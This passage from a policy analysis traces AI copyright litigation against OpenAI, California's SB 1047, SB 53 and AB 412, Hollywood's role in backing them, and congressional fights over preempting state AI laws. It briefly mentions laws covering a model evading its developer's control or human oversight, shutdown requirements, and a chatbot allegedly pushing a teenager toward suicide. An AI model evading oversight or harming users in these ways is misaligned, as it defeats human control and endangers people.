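Sag replied that most of the deals in the news are for special access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, and don't prove that a developer could license everything it needs. He wrote that musicians' collecting societies such as ASCAP manage millions of rights, but that the method would not work for billions. ASCAP itself joined the music industry's brief for the plaintiffs. Neither side's examples settle whether developers could license everything they need. The deals do show that developers can license large,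 well-organised collections, which helps the Times more than it helps a blogger.

Sag thought a court should consider whether OpenAI got its books from pirated sources as part of the fourth fair-use factor, rather than treat acquiring them as a separate use, as Judge Alsup had in the Anthropic case. Separating the uses protects AI companies from claims of market dilution, as the Justice Department recognised, but it can expose them to claims over how they collected their data.

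#### The study that Stein excluded

The authors suing OpenAI tried to supply the evidence of dilution that those suing Meta had lacked. They wanted to rely on a study suggesting that AI-generated books were displacing books by people, and their expert Michael Lasinski wrote a supplemental report.

OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to exclude both. Albanese reports that OpenAI's lawyers accused the study's author of not disclosing a funding conflict of interest. The author denied this, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request. Stein granted the request in a single paragraph on 6 October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

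The authors have lost evidence on the question that decided the Meta case, though Stein's order does not mean the study was wrong, and he can still accept dilution as a legal theory. The unions' quotation and the publishers' warnings cannot replace sales figures. An economist would need to separate the effect of AI books from everything else that changes what people buy, which a prediction in a brief cannot do.

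### No known brief from an AI safety group

None of the filers named by Hendrix, Kang, Fischer, Albanese or Rijo campaigns mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Their lists do not cover every signatory, so a smaller group could have joined a brief unnoticed. The closest organisation they name is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on AI regulation and human rights. In 2023 it asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new commercial versions of GPT. It filed in this case without declaring a side.

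AI safety groups had little reason to file, because Stein is deciding whether OpenAI could lawfully copy books and articles, not whether its models are dangerous. The Justice Department raised the pace of AI development, but only to argue that slowing it would threaten national security.

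## Hollywood's support for California's AI safety bill

AI safety groups seem to have stayed out of the copyright case against OpenAI, but they had found allies in Hollywood two years earlier. In September 2024 the actors' union and more than 125 entertainers urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI disasters. The bill would have given the entertainers no new rights over their work, voices or faces. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* called the campaign the first organised celebrity effort to regulate AI beyond the entertainment industry's own interests.

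### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. Three groups sponsored it: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth-run group; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. According to Andrews in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, the bill covered companies that spent $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one, so at first it would have applied to only a handful.

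Under the bill, a company planning to spend, for example, $150 million on a new model would have had to write a safety plan and install a way to shut the model down before training it. The company would then have had to assess whether the model could help cause a disaster, such as a pandemic or an attack on the power grid, and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

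The company could have chosen its own safeguards. But if it neglected them and its model contributed to a disaster, the state attorney general could have sued. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers and begun the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Wiener softened it in August after talking to AI companies. The Assembly also passed it, and Newsom had until 30 September to decide whether to sign it.

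### How the bill divided technologists

Google, Meta and OpenAI all wrote letters against SB 1047, and the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned even harder. They warned that companies would leave California and that the United States would lose its lead over China. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any covered company doing business in the state, so moving a company's head office would not exempt it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the threat to leave "just theater".

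NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) raised a more serious objection, that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view, the state should punish someone who uses a model to attack a hospital, rather than regulate the model's maker. That approach works for most crimes, but it works badly if the attacker is beyond the reach of American courts or if a model does the damage without being told to.

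The Chamber of Progress, which later filed a brief for OpenAI, signed that letter. It also released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down", according to Government Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*.

Developers of open-weight models worried about the bill's shutdown requirement, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but not copies that people have already downloaded. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The requirement applied only while the developer controlled the model.

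A developer could still reasonably fear having to defend itself against liability for a copy that a stranger had altered, because stripping the safeguards from a model can cost far less than $10 million. Few small open-source developers would have reached the $100 million threshold themselves, but many build on models that Meta and other large companies give away, and would have suffered if those companies had stopped. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched with more than fifty founding members, favoured a veto to protect "open innovation".

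Prominent AI researchers were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI, supported the bill. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. More than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, though several of their employers were lobbying against it. Anthropic was the exception among the large developers. After Wiener made changes it had asked for, the company told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

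Politicians and billionaires were just as divided. Elon Musk supported the bill, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposed it. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed it, although a Democratic state senator had written it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw "substantial problems" after the August changes.

### What the actors asked for

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, wrote to Newsom that the bill would make developers guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons. These threats have little to do with acting, but the union said it knew the dangers of AI "all too well" because people had already used it to make pornographic deepfakes of some members and copy the likenesses of others. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published the letter along with similar ones from the National Organization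 for Women and Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women.

The union was then following 18 other AI bills, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside its own industry that it had backed.

The entertainers' letter appeared on 24 September. J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal signed it, along with Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who later helped found the Creators Coalition on AI. The union's president, its chief negotiator and twelve members of its national board also signed.

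It is not entirely clear who organised the letter, but it seems to have come from inside Hollywood. An anonymous person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written it. The safety groups sponsoring the bill were meanwhile looking for influencers to post videos, and offered them talking points and draft scripts.

The signatories did not claim to be experts, and for evidence they relied on the letter from AI company employees, which warned that powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain. They thanked Newsom for protecting performers in other bills, then wrote that this one "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". They also reminded him that they had voted for him. Some had done more than vote, including Abrams, who had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign.

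Not all of the bill's supporters shared the safety groups' fears. The comedian Adam Conover, who posted a video supporting the bill, dismissed much of the talk about a "robot uprising" as marketing but thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks. The president of the National Organization for Women saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Unlike Bruce Yandle's bootleggers, who supported a rule because it made them money, actors would not have profited from SB 1047. But their union had just been through a long strike partly over AI, so it had good reason to want AI companies supervised.

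#### The bills that Newsom did sign

A week before the letter appeared, Newsom had gone to the union's headquarters to sign two bills it had championed. AB 2602 protected performers who sign contracts covering digital replicas of themselves, and AB 1836 covered replicas of dead performers. Some celebrities felt that Newsom had "played them", according to The Verge's anonymous source. They suspected he had signed these bills with great fanfare so that people would overlook a veto of the AI safety bill, which they called the "big one", though others still trusted him.

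If the replica laws were a concession meant to quiet the union's leaders, they failed, because the leaders signed the letter supporting SB 1047 a week later. The laws may still have made a veto easier, because Newsom could say he had already done something for actors.

The voice actors had a similar experience. *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress*, a letter on the National Association of Voice Actors' website, asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, which makes developers publish a general summary of their training data. He signed AB 2013 but not SB 1047, the safety groups' bill. The artists' side of the alliance thus won three laws that September.

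### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, five days after the entertainers' letter. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for trivial tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve.

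About twelve days earlier, the governor had given different reasons. In an interview at a technology conference, he worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and said of California's position in AI, "I want to maintain our dominance". These reasons were much closer to what the industry had been telling him. They also conflict with his later ones, because concern about small models would favor a broader law, while concern about open-source developers would favor a narrower one.

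On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, became one of the group's three leaders.

### AB 412, a copyright bill without safety groups

In March 2025 the actors' union returned to Sacramento with a bill about its own concerns, AB 412, which it sponsored with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. The bill would have let copyright owners find out whether an AI company had trained on their work. Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, who had also signed the letter for SB 1047, said at a press conference, "The copyright owners need to know" (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

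AB 2013 had already required developers to provide a general summary of their training data, but an illustrator could not tell from a summary whether her pictures had been used. The first version of AB 412 would have required developers to list every copyrighted work they had used. Opponents objected that there is no searchable database of copyrights to check against.

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then tried another method, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained. The illustrator would run her picture through a program that turns it into a short code called a fingerprint. Cropping or resizing the picture barely changes the code, and nobody can rebuild the picture from it. She would send the code to the developer, who would look for similar codes in the training data. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of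 Chicago, told the committee that developers could compute the codes once, at negligible cost.

Industry groups replied that companies clean and sort their data before training, so a match would not prove that they had used the picture. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) records that Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the detailed technical rules. Developers would only have to give owners a way to ask, and to answer within thirty days. An owner who got no answer could sue for at least $1,000, and each further day of delay would count as a new violation. The bill would exempt models trained only on licensed works and models that universities used solely for noncommercial research.

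EFF, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge opposed the bill along with the technology industry. EFF argued in 2026 that developers could not possibly comply and that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies. It objected most strongly to the duty to keep a list of works, which the later amendments removed.

#### Who supported each bill

The committee records from March 2025 to June 2026 show no group that campaigns mainly on catastrophic risk among AB 412's supporters or opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) lists unions, illustrators, photographers, voice actors, Democratic Party clubs and more than 23,000 individuals in support. Safety groups had little to gain from the bill, because it would have let only copyright owners ask about a model's training data, and only about their own works. A researcher could not have used it to look for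 dangerous biology papers in that data.

The two causes had more opponents in common than supporters. Nine business groups, including the state Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed or wanted changes to SB 53, the safety bill that followed SB 1047. All nine also opposed AB 412. Only four organisations supported both bills: the state's Democratic Party, its labour federation, TechEquity Action and the Transparency Coalition. EFF, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge appear on neither side of SB 53.

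The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025. The bill received no vote in the Senate until June 2026, when two committees approved it. On 13 August the California Senate Appropriations Committee "held" the bill "in committee" (*Senate Appropriations Hearing Results*, 2026), which effectively killed it. The published results don't include a reason, so it is unclear whether the committee held the bill because of its cost, the industry's lobbying or something else.

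### What survived in SB 53

Wiener's next safety bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a modest plan to protect whistleblowers and create CalCompute. In a report that June, Newsom's experts recommended that AI companies tell the public more about how they handle risks, and Wiener built the rest of the bill on their advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
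|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required and published |
| Way to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Removed before passage |
| Models with unreasonable risks | No release | Company must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Penalties | Liability for disasters | Up to $1 million for breaking the bill's rules or the company's own plan |
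| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, except contractors |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

The strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take a very large amount of computing to train. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition specifically includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. Companies must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

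SB 53 therefore kept the duty to have a safety plan but dropped most of the provisions that would have let the state judge whether the plan was good enough. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. The company approved of replacing the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" with disclosure rules.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists many safety organisations as supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. Parents' groups and children's advocates also supported the bill. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Encode, formerly Encode Justice, helped organise a letter in which more than twenty technology and youth safety groups compared AI with social media.

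No actors' or artists' organisation is on the list of SB 53's registered supporters, not even the union that had publicly fought for its predecessor, SB 1047. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, and individual entertainers may have helped without registering. The union was also sponsoring AB 412 in the same session. SB 53 faced much weaker opposition than SB 1047 had, so Wiener may not have needed famous allies.

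### Did the entertainers make a difference?

Newsom vetoed the bill despite Hollywood's support. He had said that his decision might depend on "who the last person on the call was". Some of his best-known supporters appealed to him in the final week, but his veto message does not mention them.

The celebrities could have influenced what Newsom did next. He had just disappointed Jane Fonda and the actors' union, which gave him a reason to show that he took AI safety seriously, and he appointed his experts on the day of the veto. The sponsors said afterward that SB 1047 had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement, and they counted more than 180 artists among the bill's supporters (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024)). But Hinton, Musk, a large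 service workers' union and more than a hundred AI company employees had also pressed Newsom, and nobody can separate the celebrities' effect from theirs.

When SB 53 became law, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited a campaign led by Wiener and the three sponsoring groups. Sponsors tend to emphasise their own work, and the changes to the bill probably mattered more than any campaign. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the biggest models, yet he signed a law that also exempts most smaller companies from its main duties. His own experts had warned against setting rules by the size of the developer. The removal of audits, shutdown rules and liability for disasters therefore explains his change of mind better than his stated objection does.

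The outcomes of the two later bills are weak evidence that Hollywood's support matters little, because the bills would have affected AI companies very differently. AB 412 had the actors' union as a sponsor and died, but it would have helped copyright owners gather evidence for lawsuits against AI companies. SB 53 passed with no entertainers' group on its list of supporters, but it mostly required large developers to publish what several of them were already publishing voluntarily. The union had also won its replica laws in 2024, when it asked Newsom for something that burdened AI companies much less.

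## The fights over blocking state AI laws

Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Congress came close to punishing states for passing laws like it. Republican leaders wanted to freeze state regulation of AI for ten years. The freeze was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Musicians, bereaved parents, unions, Republican governors and AI safety advocates all opposed it. Its main sponsor tried to save it by exempting the laws that musicians and parents cared about most, and politicians offered similar bargains in 2026.

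### The ten-year freeze

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters of the moratorium argued that conflicting state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with fifty sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

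Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed the ban in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 votes, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority if everything in it concerns the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A state that regulated AI would lose access to a $42 billion broadband fund.

The Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, accepted the provision on 21 June, according to CFO Dive. Over the following week, Cruz reduced the penalty so that states would lose only their share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Opponents still warned that the full $42 billion was at risk. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the commerce secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new money and its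 condition. Axios concluded that the link to broadband had "backfired" because groups quickly mobilised to warn of this risk and the parliamentarian looked at the provision more closely.

Inside Privacy counted legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Cruz's home state of Texas, called the plan "federal overreach". The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit whose work includes AI safety, was also lobbying Congress. ARI talked about states' rights and consumer protection, and said new worries about jobs or online safety were likely to come up within ten years.

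### Senator Blackburn and the ELVIS Act

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a more specific complaint, which concerned her state's 2024 ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security). The law lets performers stop people from using AI to imitate their voices without consent, and it also protects record labels that have contracts with the performers. Nashville's country music industry had campaigned for it.

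In May 2025 Blackburn defended the ELVIS Act at a Senate hearing on deepfakes, where the country singer Martina McBride testified for a similar federal bill, the NO FAKES Act. "Until we pass something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium," Blackburn said, according to Tech Policy Press. She wanted Congress to pass a national version of Tennessee's law first, though she did not object in principle to overriding state laws.

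On 26 June, Cruz said his proposal would not affect Tennessee's law (Privacy Daily, *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). Blackburn was not satisfied, and her vote may have been decisive. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were already defending the states, and Susan Collins later co-sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium. If those three had voted with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, the amendment would have failed on a 50–50 tie, and Blackburn could have supplied the fifty-first vote.

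### The five-year compromise

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt several kinds of state law, including laws on child safety online and on a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". According to Axios (2025), Blackburn said she was pleased that states could keep protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

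Cruz's deal offered one member of the opposing coalition, Blackburn, the protections she had asked for, covering the ELVIS Act and children. It offered nothing to people who wanted states to regulate AI systems more generally. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists laws that the deal would still have blocked. They include a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, a Maine law against passing off chatbots as people, and California's AB 2013, which makes developers summarise their training data. Cantwell opposed the deal and described its worst case, including threats to decades-old robocall laws. But the deal exempted nothing resembling a law that directly regulates AI developers.

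California had not yet passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. Under the compromise, the state could have enforced such a law only by giving up its share of the $500 million, and perhaps other broadband money if Cantwell was right. A performer worried about voice cloning could have accepted the terms on Sunday night, but they offered nothing to someone worried about AI-assisted biological weapons.

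#### The flaw in the exemption

The deal may not have protected the ELVIS Act either. That same evening, Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* (2025) that the exemption applied only to laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". They read this condition as covering every kind of law on the list, partly because a comma separated it from the last item. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court would probably have found that burden disproportionate and refused to exempt the law.

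Even if a court would have disagreed, companies could have sued to test the question. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it merely named some laws that the moratorium would have exempted anyway. That reading is possible, but a state would have had to enforce its laws for five years without knowing which reading the courts would accept.

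ARI, a safety group, told senators that the loophole covered "even the ELVIS Act". This argument was effective because it gave musicians their own reason to reject the deal, whether or not they cared about Colorado's discrimination law or the risks of advanced AI.

#### Thirty-six hours

Opponents responded within a day. Cantwell's office published about two dozen of their statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Songwriters of North America said the deal still took away states' freedom to legislate and was "far too tech industry-friendly". The Writers Guild of America East told its members to call their senators. EFF, which disagrees with both groups about AI training, also opposed the moratorium. More than 130 organisations focused on children, consumers and responsible innovation objected that state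 laws written for AI "burden AI systems by design".

On the right, the activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's podcast to call their senators about "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press.

On Monday night Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", she told the Senate, in a speech quoted by Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She said Congress had not passed the NO FAKES Act or an online privacy law, but the states had acted. Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, senators, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 for the amendment.

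### Who defeated the moratorium

The lopsided vote makes the victory look easier than it was. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium had seemed likely to survive hours earlier. Cruz claimed it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to the deal. Once she abandoned it, few senators had anything to gain from defending an unpopular measure that was going to fail. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the moratorium. He sponsored the NO FAKES Act with Blackburn and opposed Trump's whole budget bill, so even his vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of AI.

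Blackburn held out against the moratorium, agreed to a compromise, and then went back to opposing it. Musicians were part of the reason she first held out. They had given her, a conservative senator, a popular state law to defend, and Cruz evidently believed he had to make an exception for it. But Blackburn had also worked on children's online safety for years, and the compromise exempted laws on both subjects. In her floor speech she mentioned children before entertainers. Parents had also made a powerful appeal to lawmakers. Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to them that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity".

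Musicians could not have won alone, because their senator, Blackburn, had already accepted wording on Sunday that appeared to protect them. She changed her mind after a day in which lawyers attacked the wording, children's groups said it failed children, and conservative broadcasters turned her own voters against it. The Dallas Express reported that Davis later gave most of the credit to his own organisation and Bannon's show. They probably reached Republicans whom Common Sense Media could not, but campaigners usually overstate their own role.

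States' rights explain the breadth of the opposition better than its timing. The governors and attorneys general made it respectable for Republicans to vote against a measure Trump had praised, but they had already been objecting for weeks when Blackburn made the deal. The threat to broadband money likewise helped opponents mobilise, but Cruz had already reduced the formal penalty by the time the deal collapsed.

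The public argument hardly touched on catastrophic risks from AI. None of the statements that Cantwell's office collected mentions loss of human control or biological weapons. Safety advocates were therefore free to pass SB 53 largely because other people had objected to blocking state AI laws. Most of those people had no particular reason to keep defending that freedom if they later got what they wanted.

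The large music organisations praised the result. The Human Artistry Campaign said the ban would have stopped states from requiring "greater transparency about whose art was copied", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*. The compromise had no exemption for transparency laws, so it gave the campaign only part of what it wanted. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, also celebrated and mentioned the deepfake laws in Tennessee, California and Illinois. But these organisations spoke after the vote, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted a properly drafted exemption for deepfake laws alone.

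Protecting the states' powers also had practical benefits. Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025) explained that states often legislate faster than Congress, and that a company may follow one state's rules everywhere. The ELVIS Act had served as a prototype for the NO FAKES Act. A week after the vote, Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, repeated that states should be free to act until Congress passed the NO FAKES Act, her Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a privacy law. Her list also showed anyone who wanted to override the states what they would have to offer her.

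### The NO FAKES Act and free speech

In September 2025 Cruz said the moratorium was "not at all dead", Biometric Update reported. The NO FAKES Act soon became part of a new attempt to limit state AI laws. Its sponsors introduced a revised version on 20 May 2026, the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

The bill's digital replica right would belong to everyone in the United States, not just performers. If someone used AI to make a singer appear to endorse a diet pill, the singer could sue whoever distributed the video and tell a website to remove it. The bill also covers services designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas. Manfredi (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* that the right could pass to the singer's heirs and last up to 70 years after death.

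According to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, the bill would let a living person license their likeness only in writing, for specifically described uses and for at most ten years. These limits reduce the risk that a young performer signs away control for life, but Hogg and Garcia thought ten years was too long. Like the ELVIS Act, the bill includes a provision for record labels that have contracts with artists.

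The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the actors' union had gathered more than 16,000 signatures for it and that YouTube and TikTok supported it. RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* also counted AI developers among the supporters. The developers' support is not very surprising, because the bill mostly burdens people who make or host replicas and does not require an AI company to buy licences for training data or test a model for dangerous abilities. An AI company that feared state safety laws might consider the NO FAKES Act a minor concession in exchange for getting rid of them.

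#### Why critics expect too much removal

The most common objection to the bill concerns free speech. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, so a comedian could lawfully post an AI-generated video of a senator singing. But if the senator complained, the website would have to decide whether the video was parody. Websites that made no good-faith effort to remove unlawful replicas could owe up to $750,000 for a single work, but would lose very little by deleting a lawful joke. NetChoice, a trade body for technology companies, warned that the bill would therefore encourage websites to "aggressively over-remove lawful content".

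The sponsors answer that the comedian could send the website a counter-notice explaining that it had made a mistake. NetChoice called this system unworkable. Even a good system would be too slow for some political jokes, which may lose their point within days. But a duty to make a good-faith effort is more forgiving than a rule that punishes every mistake, so the danger depends partly on how courts interpret that duty.

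Senators from both parties shared the concern. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, feared the bill could "inadvertently chill free speech". Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the new version was much better but wanted more work on its requirements for streaming services, game developers and small websites. The committee still approved the bill.

NetChoice also complained that the bill failed to create the uniform national standard its sponsors had promised. According to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), the bill would override *future* state laws on digital replicas. Its supporters in the music industry therefore accept some preemption if they get a federal right in return.

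### A bargain for performers and parents

Ten days before the committee vote, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Blackburn was negotiating a larger bargain with the White House. Under the proposed deal, Congress would override some state AI laws in exchange for passing the NO FAKES Act, KOSA and rules requiring websites or app stores to check users' ages. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that the override would last three years, though Axios attributed the three-year term to a separate House bill.

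Blackburn's position had not changed. She had always been willing to limit state laws once federal ones replaced them, and these were two of the laws she had asked for a year earlier. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that a legislative victory or an endorsement from Trump would help her. Her office promised that the package was not "blanket pre-emption". But it is unclear whether the package would have overridden laws such as SB 53, so safety advocates could not tell how much they could lose.

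The record labels welcomed the part of the package that concerned them. After the committee vote, RIAA head Mitch Glazier said he looked forward to the NO FAKES Act becoming law "later this year" (Complete Music Update, 2026). RIAA's *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing* also highlighted that the White House's plan for AI legislation supported such protections. That plan had other aims the labels might not share, but Glazier's statements don't show whether the labels would have accepted losing state laws on training data in exchange for these protections.

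Children's groups were less willing to trade. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that they were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, even though the package included KOSA, which many of them had sought for years. House Republicans and Democrats were meanwhile considering a different version of KOSA that dropped its central requirement that online services take reasonable steps to prevent harm, so accepting the trade could have meant giving up state protections for a weaker federal law.

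Some opponents disliked the package for the opposite reason. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wanted relief from state AI rules but saw KOSA and the NO FAKES Act as threats to free speech. It called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" and advised the administration to walk away. White House officials disagreed about how many state laws to override. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a conservative leader who had doubts about preemption but said this was the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the "populist AI revolt".

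Cruz, who had lost his own deal with Blackburn, did not help her with this one. He told Trump in the Oval Office that he saw no way for it to get 60 votes in the Senate. "I don't know of a single Democrat supporting this bill", he said later, in a recording on PolitiQuote. The website labels the remark as about the NO FAKES Act, but that bill had seven Democratic co-sponsors, so Cruz must have meant the whole package. If he was right, Democrats liked the individual bills but refused to give up state AI laws to pass them.

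### A bargain for safety advocates

Another proposal paired preemption with safety rules that advocates wanted. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The draft also included auditing standards and penalties of up to $1 million a day.

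In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could enforce the new standards.

The draft was a serious offer to people worried about catastrophe. California lawmakers had removed outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, and a federal law would apply in every state. Performers and illustrators would have fared worse, because the bill would have overridden AB 2013, the California law on disclosing training data, as Trahan's office confirmed. Blackburn's package would have given performers and parents something in return for losing state laws, whereas the main beneficiaries of this draft would have been safety advocates, and artists would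 have lost one of their few victories.

The two safety groups quoted in Roll Call refused to give up their allies' state laws in exchange for a federal version of their own, though neither gave artists' interests as its main reason. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms while the technology was moving fast. ARI had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for taking loss of control seriously but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer protection that did more than the draft.

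In September, Cruz, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar began discussing stronger terms. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that developers would have to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, but the company could challenge the decision in court. This would have reversed one of the safety groups' biggest losses, since California had dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models when SB 53 replaced SB 1047. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators had published no text, and the account relied on anonymous aides and a lobbyist, so it was too early to judge how much power the government would get.

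### Cruz's objection and the new Congress

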